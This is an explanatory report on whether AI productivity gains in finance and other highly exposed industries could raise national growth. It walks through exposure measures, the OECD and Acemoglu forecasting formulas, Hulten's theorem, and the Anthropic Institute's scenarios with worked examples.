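# Whether AI productivity gains in finance and other highly exposed industries are large enough to drive national growth

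## What is AI exposure, and why does finance stand out?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise a country's economic growth by letting people produce more per hour of work. Economists who forecast this expect much of the growth to come from a handful of industries whose employees work mostly with text, numbers and computer code. Finance, which includes banks, insurers, securities dealers and asset managers, is one of the largest of these industries and produces about a twelfth of US output. Judging whether gains there could lift national growth requires a few economic terms and an understanding of what researchers mean when they call an industry "exposed" to AI.

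### Productivity in a claims office

A hypothetical firm settles insurance claims. In a week, its ten employees work 400 hours and settle 1,000 claims, for which insurers pay $60,000. The firm spends $20,000 of that on goods and services from other businesses, such as legal reports, phone service and electricity. The remaining $40,000 is its *value added*, which is its output minus what it buys from others. Wages take $28,000 of the value added, and the owners keep the rest. Statisticians subtract the purchases to avoid counting other businesses' output twice. The sum of value added over all industries is gross domestic product (GDP), apart from taxes and subsidies on products.

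*Labour productivity* is real output (output adjusted for price changes) per hour worked. The claims office produces $100 of value added an hour. If an AI tool reads the files and drafts the letters, the same 1,000 claims might take 320 hours instead of 400. Hours would fall by 20% with no change in output, so labour productivity would rise by 25%, to $125 an hour.

Economists split that 25% rise in output per hour into two parts. The first is *capital deepening*, a rise in the capital available to each worker. The office still has all its desks and computers, so there is more equipment for each remaining hour of work. The second is *total factor productivity* (TFP), the growth in output that remains after accounting for labour and capital, and a rough measure of better methods and technology. The usual calculation weights each input by its share of value added, here 70% for labour and 30%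 for capital. With those weights, capital deepening raises output per hour by about 7% and TFP raises it by about 17%, which compound to 25%.

This assumes the tool is free. If the firm rents it for $2,000 a week, value added drops to $38,000 and labour productivity rises by 19% instead of 25%. Counting hours saved therefore overstates the gain whenever somebody has to pay for the AI.

Labour productivity and TFP can move in opposite directions. In US finance and insurance, output per hour rose 2.2% in 2024 while TFP fell 0.8%, according to *Finance and Insurance* from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. TFP fell because the industry's combined inputs grew faster than its output. The bureau counts energy, materials and bought-in services among those inputs, along with labour and capital.

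Contributions to national growth are measured in *percentage points a year*. A rise in growth from 1.5% to 2.0% a year, for example, is a gain of 0.5 points. The claims office's 25%, by contrast, is a one-time increase in the level of productivity. Once everyone in the office uses the tool, productivity growth there returns to its old rate unless the tool keeps improving. A 5% productivity gain across a whole economy, spread over ten years, adds about 0.5 points a year to growth for those ten years and nothing afterwards.

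### How researchers measure exposure

*AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's or industry's tasks that AI could speed up substantially, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study used O\*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs with no loss of quality.

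Each task got one of three labels. It was directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could halve the time needed to do it, and in a middle category if that would require extra software built on top of the model, such as a program that searches a firm's own files. Otherwise it was unexposed. Human annotators and OpenAI's model GPT-4 rated the tasks separately.

Averaging the task scores gives a score for each job, and averaging the job scores gives one for each industry. Suppose a loan clerk has ten equally important tasks, and ChatGPT would halve the time for two of them on its own and for four more with added software. The clerk's exposure is 20% on the narrowest measure, 40% on the middle one, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software, and 60% on the widest. The occupation averages usually give double weight to tasks that O\*NET marks as "core". Human ratings put exposure across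 all tasks in the database at 15% on the narrowest measure, 31% on the middle one and 47% on the widest.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and they guessed that time savings in real workplaces would fall short of their estimates. Their annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure for 81% of tasks, but each marked only about one task in seven as directly exposed, and random labelling at that rate would produce agreement about 75% of the time. Agreement was much better for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

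Human raters rated every task of financial quantitative analysts as exposed when they allowed for added software, and GPT-4 rated accountants and auditors the same way. But investment fund managers, financial managers and insurance appraisers for car damage were among the five occupations whose scores varied most. Raters also tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight or judgement, and finance has many of those.

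The scores are also dated, because they describe what the GPT-3.5 generation of models could do, alone or with software around them. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in an essay published by the AI company Cohere, point out that the scores have become central to the debate on the future of work, and argue that their limitations have grown as people use them further from when and where they were made. Today's models can do far more than GPT-3.5, so the scores probably understate what is technically possible now, though they could still overstate what happens in an actual bank.

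### From exposure to gain

An industry can be highly exposed to AI without gaining anything from it. If half of the tasks in the claims office are exposed but the owner never buys the tool, the office has 50% exposure and no productivity gain. Eloundou and colleagues caution that the technical feasibility reflected in their scores does not guarantee higher labour productivity, because social, economic and regulatory conditions also matter.

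Public discussion often confuses three quantities. Exposure describes what AI could speed up. The *adoption rate* is the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core work. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, economists at the OECD, choose this strict definition in a policy brief on their 2025 paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. It excludes firms whose staff only occasionally draft an email with a chatbot. The *task-level gain* is the measured improvement in speed or output when a worker does a given task with AI. In the experiments that Filippucci and colleagues cite, this gain is about 14% in customer service and as high as 56% in coding.

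A task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, which would raise output per hour by at least 100%. Customer-service agents who worked with AI gained only about 14%, so actual gains can be far below the exposure threshold.

Forecasters multiply the three quantities to get an industry's gain. If half of all tasks are exposed, 40% of firms use AI and the task-level gain is 30%, the industry's gain is 6%. Even that 6% depends on the time saved turning into output. If AI drafts a settlement letter in a minute but the letter then waits two days for a manager's signature, the customer gets it no sooner, and the firm produces no more than before unless the employee has other useful work to do.

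### What finance consists of, and how big it is

US statisticians sort the finance industry by three activities. Some firms raise money, by taking deposits or issuing securities, and use it to make loans or buy financial assets. Insurers pool risk by collecting premiums, investing the reserves and paying out claims. The rest provide specialised services that support lending, insurance and employee benefits. The industry includes the central bank but not real estate, although official tables often list finance and real estate side by side and some headline figures combine them.

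TheCityUK's *Key facts about UK-based financial and related professional services 2026* (2026) counts 388,000 people working in UK banking in 2024, 314,000 in insurance, 77,000 in fund management and 314,000 in other financial services. TheCityUK is the industry's lobby group, but the figures are based on official data.

Much of these people's work involves documents and data. Underwriters and loan officers read applications, and claims staff read medical and repair reports. Compliance staff check customers and transactions against the rules. Analysts research companies, call-centre agents answer questions about accounts, and programmers maintain the software that all of this runs on. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY, told the World Economic Forum that AI was already speeding up research, analysis, compliance and drafting in financial and professional services (Grosskurth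 and Di Battista, *Chief economists have clear ideas about where AI will boost productivity*). EY advises companies on AI and so has an interest in that view, but the tasks Daco listed fit the exposure scores, in which occupations that depend on writing and programming rank high.

But exposure varies within the industry. The United States had about 330,000 bank tellers in 2024, more than its 245,000 loan officers. O\*NET places tellers among occupations that take three to twelve months of preparation. Human raters gave that group an average exposure of 16% on the middle measure, compared with 47% for occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree. A bank with many branches has a lot of work that a language model cannot speed up much.

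Filippucci and colleagues use the same task scores to rank industries. The five most exposed are finance, ICT services (software and data services), telecoms, publishing and media, and professional services such as law, accounting and consulting. Between 50% and 80% of tasks in these industries are exposed, depending on whether one assumes a 2023 language model alone or one with added software. In farming, mining and construction, the range is roughly 10% to 30%.

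Finance stands out because it is highly exposed to AI and accounts for a large share of output, particularly in the United States and the UK. Publishing is also highly exposed, but it is small, so its productivity gains would matter less for national growth.

| | Finance, share of output | Finance, share of jobs | Five most exposed industries, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.0% (third quarter of 2025) | about 4% (2026) | about 25% |
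| United Kingdom | 8.8% (2023) | about 3% (2024) | about 23% |
| Euro area | 4.6% (2025) | 2.3% (2025) | about 15% in Germany and Italy |

The US output share comes from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Value Added by Industry* (2026) and is probably a little low by now. In spring 2026, the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* series (2026) listed the industry's value added for 2025 as $2,442 billion. The St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), updated in September, shows an annual rate of at least $2,641 billion in each of the last three quarters of 2025 and $2,935 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The industry had 6.66 million employees in April 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Finance and Insurance* (2026), out of roughly 160 million US payroll jobs.

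The UK's 8.8% comes from the Wikipedia article *Financial services in the United Kingdom*. A widely quoted higher figure, 11%, includes accountants, lawyers and management consultants. Subtracting those three professions from TheCityUK's figures leaves about £200 billion for finance itself in 2025, or between 7% and 8% of inflation-adjusted output. The euro area figures come from the European Central Bank's *Economic Bulletin, Issue 4 / 2026* (2026).

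In all three places, finance's share of output is about twice its share of jobs, or more. TheCityUK reports that UK finance produced £110.70 of output per hour in 2025, against £43.10 for the whole economy. The output share is what matters for national growth, because a 10% gain in an industry with 8% of GDP adds more than a 10% gain in one with 4%, however many people work in each. These output figures should be treated with some caution, because statisticians have to estimate much of what a bank produces rather than calculate it from listed prices.

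### Two questions

Whether AI productivity gains in an industry are large enough to drive national growth depends on the size of the gains, the industry's share of the economy, and how much of the gains passes through to everyone else. For example, a bank that cuts its costs may charge customers less or keep the difference as profit. The employees it no longer needs may or may not find productive jobs elsewhere.

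The share of the economy exposed to AI depends on which industries are counted, and the sources differ on this. Some of the evidence covers only finance, which is about 8% of US GDP. Much of it covers all highly exposed industries, which make up about a quarter of the US economy, and finance is only about a third of that group. Daco's remark about "financial and professional services" concerns the wider group. For the euro area, the central bank's categories for information and communication, finance, and professional and business services add up to 22% of value added, but that total includes support work such as cleaning and security, so the exposed group must be smaller.

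Whether gains in finance alone could drive national growth is a separate question from whether gains across all highly exposed industries could. Software firms and law offices might supply most of the growth, with banks adding little.

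## How do forecasters turn time saved on tasks into national growth?

Many forecasts of growth from AI use a version of a calculation that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. He multiplied the saving on a typical task by the share of the economy's work that AI could affect and that would be worth automating. Other economists have used most of the same arithmetic with different numbers, and their estimates for the United States differ by a factor of ten or more.

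### The gain in one industry

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, adapted the method to individual industries for the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries. In its simplest form, their formula multiplies the three quantities introduced earlier, counting only the rise in adoption over the period:

*Industry's TFP gain = task-level gain × exposure × rise in the adoption rate*

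The OECD study *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* provides numbers for all three. Its task-level gain is 30%, the average of the three most precisely estimated effects from experiments. For exposure in finance, it uses the figures given earlier, 50% without added software and 80% with it. For adoption, the economists assume that AI will follow the S-shaped path of earlier technologies, which spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once few firms were left to adopt them. By 2034, adoption in the United States and the UK reaches 30% if AI spreads like electricity and about 60% if it spreads like mobile phones.

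With these inputs, the ten-year gain for finance is:

- at the low end, 30% × 50% × 30% = 4.5%
- at the high end, 30% × 80% × 60% = 14.4%

Spread evenly over the decade, that is TFP growth of between 0.4% and 1.4% a year within finance.

The calculation assumes that adoption starts from zero, but Filippucci and colleagues put it at 5% to 15% in most countries in 2024, so some of the projected rise has already happened. If a tenth of financial firms were already using AI in their core work at the start, adoption would rise by 20 to 50 percentage points instead of 30 to 60, and the gain would be between 3% and 12%.

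The OECD's own figures for finance are higher. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a summary of the OECD work, gives ten-year TFP gains of 15% to 20% for ICT, finance and professional services, against 1% to 2% for farming, fishing and mining. The 2024 study's average adoption rate was at most 40%, which would produce a gain of only 9.6% at 80% exposure. The most likely explanation is a scenario in Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 presentation of *Miracle or Myth*, in which some industries adopt AI much faster than others while the average stays at 40%. Finance would need an adoption rate of roughly 63% to 83% to gain 15% to 20%. That is plausible for an industry at the top of the exposure ranking, so 14.4% is not an upper limit.

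The 14.4% estimate may also be too high because the formula assumes that a firm that adopts AI uses it for every exposed task. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% if larger employers count for more. But it assumes that AI was doing only 10% of the work it could affect in mid-2026, because adopters use it on few tasks and only some of the time. An adoption rate of 60% could therefore mean that AI does far less than 60% of the exposed work.

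The task-level gain is uncertain too. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, a companion to a 2026 paper, reviews seven studies from the United States, Europe and Asia and reports an average gain of 37%. Using 37% instead of 30% would raise the high-end figure for finance from 14.4% to 17.8%. Such experiments tested older models than the ones firms use now, so the gains could be larger today. But in *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers*, a study of the Finnish economy, Kuusi (2025) warns that results from experiments and early adopters may not carry over to ordinary firms, and that estimates of the net gain must account for the cost of adopting AI.

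### Adding up the industries

Forecasters use *Hulten's theorem*, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, to estimate the national productivity gain from gains in individual industries. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one industry raises national productivity by that gain times the industry's weight in the economy. Adding these contributions across all industries gives the national gain.

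The right weight depends on how one defines the industry's gain. If the gain is in value added, the weight is the industry's share of GDP. If it is in everything the industry produces, including what came from suppliers, the weight is the industry's sales divided by GDP, which economists call its *Domar weight*. Domar weights add up to more than 100% because a legal report, for example, counts in both the law firm's sales and those of the insurer that bought it.

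The claims office from the previous section sells $60,000 of services a week and buys $20,000 of inputs, so its value added is $40,000. Suppose that it belongs to a tiny economy with a GDP of $1 million a week, and that it finds a way to produce 10% more with the same staff, equipment and purchases. At unchanged prices, its sales rise by $6,000. Its purchases have not changed, so value added also rises by $6,000, which is 15%. Hulten's theorem gives the same answer either way:

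- with the Domar weight, 10% × 6% = 0.6% of GDP
- with the value-added weight, 15% × 4% = 0.6% of GDP

A forecaster who pairs a gain with the wrong weight gets the wrong answer. Multiplying the 10% by the value-added weight gives 0.4%, which is a third too low, and multiplying the 15% by the Domar weight gives 0.9%, which is 50% too high.

Filippucci and colleagues call the difference between the two weights an "input-output multiplier". When an industry becomes more productive, it can charge other industries less, which lowers their costs. Finance sells a lot to other businesses, so some of its gains would reach the public through cheaper goods and services from those businesses.

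AI saves working time but does not reduce the electricity or legal reports a bank needs for a given amount of business, so the 4.5% to 14.4% gain for finance is best read as a gain in value added. Finance is 8% of US GDP, so this gain would raise national TFP by about 0.4% to 1.2% over ten years, or roughly 0.04 to 0.11 percentage points a year.

### Why the theorem holds only for small gains

Hulten's theorem uses the weights that industries have before the change, but a large gain alters those weights. If AI makes an industry's services much cheaper, customers may spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further gains there add less to national growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The theorem also assumes an efficient economy, in which labour and capital already work where they are worth most. Kuusi notes that the theorem's estimates can be very inaccurate when gains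 are large or when obstacles keep workers and capital from moving between industries.

For most current forecasts, the error from multiplying the inputs instead of solving the full model looks modest. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40% of that work, and labour earns 60% of income. Each use lowers costs by 0.45 in logarithms, equivalent to a productivity gain of about 57% on the task. Multiplying 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.45 gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, while the exact solution is 2.9%. In their most extreme scenario, multiplying gives 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%.

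That model does not have separate industries, so it cannot show what happens when productivity grows much faster in banks and software firms than elsewhere. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) uses an OECD model that includes 65 US industries. It projects that the Baumol effect will stay small if customers readily buy more of what becomes cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries. If neither condition holds, the effect could limit growth.

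### From TFP to labour productivity

Some forecasts give TFP growth and others give labour productivity growth, which is usually larger. When TFP rises, equipment and buildings earn more, so firms invest until capital has grown in line with output. Because of this capital deepening, output per worker rises by more than TFP did. If capital earns a third of national income, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by 1.5%.

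Kuusi reports that Acemoglu and the OECD economists both multiply productivity gains by 1.5 to account for new investment. Kuusi's own model produces multipliers between 1.75 and 1.94. The investment takes time, so a forecast that uses the full multiplier assumes that all of it arrives within the forecast period.

Two forecasts that agree can seem to differ if one is for labour productivity and the other is for TFP. The OECD study of the G7 countries projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the UK. Filippucci and colleagues' 2026 paper projects that AI will add up to 0.9 points a year to US TFP growth. Multiplying that 0.9 by 1.5 to convert it to labour productivity growth gives 1.35 points, close to the OECD study's upper estimate of 1.3.

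Kuusi's comparison with Acemoglu has a similar problem. Using inputs like Acemoglu's, Kuusi finds that AI adds 0.14 percentage points a year to Finland's economic growth, and compares this with Acemoglu's 0.07. But 0.07 is the annual gain in TFP. Acemoglu's forecast for labour productivity is about 0.1 points a year, so much of the apparent doubling comes from comparing different measures.

Readers can also mistake ten-year totals for annual rates. Reuters' headline *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) could lead them to think that annual growth will rise by 4 points. The European Central Bank's chief economist, Philip Lane, had said that AI could add more than 4 points in total over a decade, and at least 1.5 if it spreads like the internet. Those totals equal about 0.4 and 0.15 points a year.

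### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also published in 2024, use the same formula but get very different answers. Acemoglu concludes that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. That median is about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure, and it is easy to confuse with his ten-year total.

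MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's. The table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate and replaces one of his inputs at a time with theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
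| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The number of percentage points each change adds depends on the order in which the changes are made, so it is better to compare ratios. Exposure is three times as high in Aghion and Bunel's version, the share worth automating is 2.2 times as high, and the cost saving is 1.5 times as high. By this measure, exposure accounts for almost half of the gap, the share worth automating for a third, and the cost saving for only about a sixth. Because the cost saving is the input that workplace experiments can measure, more experiments on how much faster people work with AI would do little to settle the argument.

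Both exposure figures are open to doubt. Acemoglu's 20% is near the bottom of the 15% to 47% range from Eloundou and colleagues' human raters, and Aghion and Bunel's 60% is above it, although a share of tasks is not quite the same as a share of GDP. Those ratings are out of date, so 20% looks too low for what AI can do now. Acemoglu's 23% for the share worth automating is harder to judge, because it depends on what AI costs and how much firms must reorganise to use it.

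### What a time saving is worth

The OECD's low scenario from 2024 shows another reason why forecasts differ. Its adoption rate is 23%, the same as Acemoglu's figure for the share of exposed tasks worth automating, and its task-level gain of 30% is close to Acemoglu's 27%. Yet in this scenario AI adds 0.25 percentage points a year to TFP growth, almost four times Acemoglu's forecast.

Part of the gap comes from higher exposure, but about half comes from how the forecasters treat capital. Acemoglu multiplies the saving by labour's share of value added, because he assumes AI lowers only the labour cost of a task. The OECD economists skip this step. They argue that a person who finishes a task sooner also spends less time using a computer and an office, so the saving applies to capital as well as labour.

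In the claims office, TFP rose by only about 17% because hours fell by a fifth but the firm kept the same desks and computers. Under the OECD's interpretation, the firm would also need a fifth less equipment and office space, so TFP would rise by 25%, as much as labour productivity. A growing firm might achieve this by handling more work in the same building, but a firm with a long lease and a fixed software contract would not, at least for some years.

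Multiplying the estimate for finance, 4.5% to 14.4%, by Acemoglu's labour share of 53.5% reduces it to between 2.4% and 7.7% over ten years. Few summaries of these forecasts mention this accounting assumption, though it changes the result more than most disagreements about the task-level gain would.

### The OECD and ECB forecasts

In 2024, the OECD first estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity (TFP) growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The low end assumed 23% adoption of a language model on its own, and the high end assumed 40% adoption of a model with added software. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review article by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, gave a slightly higher TFP range of 0.3 to 0.7 points.

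For the G7 study later in 2025, the economists made the countries' adoption surveys more comparable and added the faster adoption path based on mobile phones. The top of the range for the United States and the UK then rose to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year. The range for Italy and Japan was only 0.2 to 0.8 points, because their highly exposed industries are smaller and their firms adopt AI more slowly. The study estimates that computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom, so the OECD's highest forecast for AI matches that boom and its lowest falls well short.

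The ECB's estimates for the euro area are lower. In December 2026, Vice-President Boris Vujčić presented staff estimates that swift and broad AI adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 points a year over the next decade, and slower adoption about half as much (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). These figures are probably for TFP, since *ECB Prepares for Digital Transformation, Anticipating Impact of AI, Tokenized Finance* (Crowdfund Insider, 2026) uses that term for the staff range of 0.2 to 0.4 points that Lane gave in a March speech. Lane also cited a similar estimate of 0.29 points for the euro area by the economist Antonin Bergeaud in that speech (ECB, 2026).

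All the forecasts in this table cover roughly ten years. An asterisk marks figures converted with the multiplier of 1.5.

| Forecast | Where | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel (median) | United States | 0.68 | about 1 |
| OECD, 2024 | United States | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| OECD, 2025 | United States and UK | 0.3 to 0.9* | 0.4 to 1.3 |
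| OECD, 2026 | United States | up to 0.9 | up to 1.35* |
| ECB, fast adoption | Euro area | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.6* |

Vujčić added that the share of euro area workers who use AI at work has doubled since 2024 to more than half, and that a typical user saves about three hours a week. If half of all workers saved three hours out of a 37-hour week, that would be about 4% of all hours worked. The ECB's fast scenario adds only 3% to 4% to TFP over a decade. Either workers overestimate the time they save, or much of that time does not turn into output. The forecasting formula does not account for the second possibility because it counts every minute saved on a task as a gain.

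### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The forecasts so far mostly treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a model that also covers AI taking over work completely and speeding up research. In it, Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the United States up to the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but the paper gives its equations and assumptions in enough detail for others to change them.

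| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI, 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI, 2030 | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
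| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The TFP and GDP gains are totals since 2024, the model's starting year. MIT Stone Center averages the TFP totals over six years and gets 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. These averages don't show how late the growth comes. The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, and in the substantial scenario AI adds 1.3 points to TFP growth in the final year alone.

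The substantial scenario adds less to annual TFP growth than Aghion and Bunel's median of 0.68 percentage points. Even in the extreme scenario, AI affects a smaller share of the economy's work than Aghion and Bunel's 60%. The extreme scenario's results are so large because AI more than doubles productivity on the work it does, and because all of this happens by 2030.

#### Why GDP rises more than TFP

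In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3% and total factor productivity (TFP) by only 3.1%. Multiplying the TFP gain by the usual 1.5 would give a GDP gain of less than 5%, and the rest of the 8.3% comes from automation.

AI can help a loan officer write a credit report, or it can write the report alone. If the cost of a report falls by the same amount either way, the effect on TFP is about the same. The effect on output per worker differs because, when AI writes the report alone, capital replaces the loan officer's labor and the officer can produce something else.

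In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of the work that people did before, and three quarters of that, or 9%, needs no worker. New tasks for people replace a quarter of the work they lost, so the net shift from workers to capital is 6.75%. In the paper's approximate formula, that shift adds 6.75% to output per worker, and lower costs add 5.4%. Other effects partly offset both gains. For example, the extra demand for computers makes capital more expensive.

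This result depends on investors supplying more capital and displaced workers finding other jobs, which the simpler forecasts largely leave out. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a larger increase than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They do so because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which takes only a year or two to build. Many displaced workers find other jobs in the model, but unemployment still rises from 3.8% to 4.6% in the substantial scenario and to 11.9% in the extreme one.

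Kuusi's model of Finland is similarly sensitive to automation. In one scenario, the share of automated tasks rises by one percentage point, and the economy grows 3.1% a year instead of 1.8%. Kuusi adds that there is little evidence so far of such permanent shifts. Forecasts of very fast growth therefore depend more on how much work AI can do without people than on how much time it saves them.

#### Why faster research adds little by 2030

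In this model, AI adds very little to growth through new inventions. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so a GDP that is 5% larger pays for 5% more research. That would raise the growth rate of ideas by at most 5%, which for TFP means growth of 1.05% a year instead of 1.00%. By 2030, the stock of ideas is 0.2% larger in the substantial scenario than without AI, and 0.6% larger in the extreme one.

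This small effect follows from how Korinek and colleagues set up the model, and they call it a probable lower bound. They leave out the possibility that research improves AI, which then automates more research. Improvements in AI enter only through the assumed gains in the table. The model also excludes robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would enter higher numbers in the first three rows, but the model cannot test that expectation.

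#### Where the assumptions come from

The starting values come from data on AI use in 2025 and 2026, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. The gain per task is also open to dispute. The model starts from productivity gains of 35% to 57%, in line with field trials and results from leading firms. An estimate based on conversations with Claude implied that people work about five times as fast on the tasks they bring to it. The lower figures are the safer starting point, because people presumably bring Claude the tasks it does best, and the conversations do not show how long people later spend checking the answers.

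To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on a task suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

Experts' forecasts also differ. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that the differences came mainly from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Two economists can therefore agree that AI will soon be able to do most of a credit analyst's work and still expect very different growth.

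The Anthropic Institute's model cannot show how much of the growth would come from finance because it divides workers by occupation, not industry. The group that AI affects makes up 62% of US employment and includes teachers, nurses and shop assistants as well as bankers and programmers. A forecast of 8% more GDP from all of their work could therefore include large gains in banking or almost none.

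## How large would the gains in finance have to be?

The forecasts described so far start with time saved on tasks and end with national growth. The same arithmetic also runs backwards, from a national target to the growth that one industry would need to reach it:

*Required industry growth = target contribution to national growth ÷ industry's share of GDP*

Finance produces 8% of US GDP. If it alone had to add 0.5 percentage points a year to US growth, its productivity would have to grow 0.5 ÷ 0.08 = 6.25 percentage points a year faster than without AI. The table shows the same calculation for other targets and for the five highly exposed industries together, which produce about 25% of US GDP. The highest target, 1.3 points, is the top of the OECD's range for US labour productivity.

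| Target, points a year | Finance alone: extra growth a year | Finance alone: extra output per hour after ten years | Five exposed industries: extra growth a year | Five exposed industries: extra output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25% | 13% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 83% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 12.5% | 225% | 4.0% | 48% |
| 1.3 | 16.25% | 350% | 5.2% | 66% |

If output per hour rose 83%, a bank could do today's work in 45% fewer hours. To add a full percentage point a year to national growth, output per hour in finance would have to more than triple.

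These rates come on top of the growth finance would have had anyway. Output per hour in US finance rose 2.2% in 2024. If that pace would continue without AI, a contribution of 0.5 points would require output per hour to grow about 8.5% a year in total, more than doubling in a decade. Baily, Byrne and colleagues noted at the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session that past IT innovations, including machine learning, are already part of the trend, so generative AI raises growth only if it contributes more than they did.

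The division also assumes that the gains arrive evenly. At the same session, McElheran, Yang and colleagues reported that AI lowered productivity at US manufacturers at first and raised it later. The early losses were concentrated in older businesses. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and banks may fare differently. But if finance gained nothing for five years, it would need gains of about 13% a year over the next five to finish the decade 83% ahead.

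After later revisions by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, finance's share of US GDP may be close to 9% instead of 8%. Finance would then need productivity growth of 5.6%, rather than 6.25%, to add 0.5 percentage points to national growth.

The smaller an industry's share of output, the larger its productivity gains must be to add the same amount to national growth. Finance produces 4.6% of euro area output, so it would need gains of 10.9% a year to add 0.5 percentage points to growth. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined share of the five exposed industries at only about 10% of value added in Mexico, Türkiye and Indonesia, so even the whole group would need gains of about 5% a year to contribute as much.

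### What current forecasts imply for finance

Under the OECD's inputs, AI would raise productivity in finance by 4.5% to 14.4% over ten years, adding 0.04 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. At the high end, finance could therefore meet the 0.1-point target, but reaching 0.5 points would require a ten-year gain almost six times as large.

More generous assumptions narrow the gap but don't close it. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD assume that AI raises productivity on a task by 30%, but they explain in the appendix to their 2026 paper why this may be too low. Some experiments report time saved and others report extra output. Earlier forecasters treated the two as the same, although a worker who needs 40% less time per task can complete 67% more tasks an hour. When they convert all seven studies to extra output, the OECD economists get an average gain of 57%, or 41% without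 the coding studies. With a 57% gain, 80% exposure and 60% adoption, productivity in finance would rise 27% over ten years and add about 0.2 points a year to national growth.

Reaching 83% at that exposure and adoption would require an average gain of about 173% on a task, which means doing it in a little over a third of the time. The largest gain in the seven studies is 126%, in an experiment with programmers.

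Adoption could go further than 60%. If every financial firm used AI on all of its exposed tasks, which make up 80% of the total, and AI halved the time each task took, hours would fall by 40% and output per hour would rise by 67%. That would add only about 0.4 percentage points a year to national growth. If AI did all of those tasks without any human time, output per hour would rise fivefold and finance could contribute 1.4 points a year. Finance alone could therefore drive national growth only if AI took over most of its work completely, and either customers wanted far more financial services or displaced workers found equally valuable work elsewhere.

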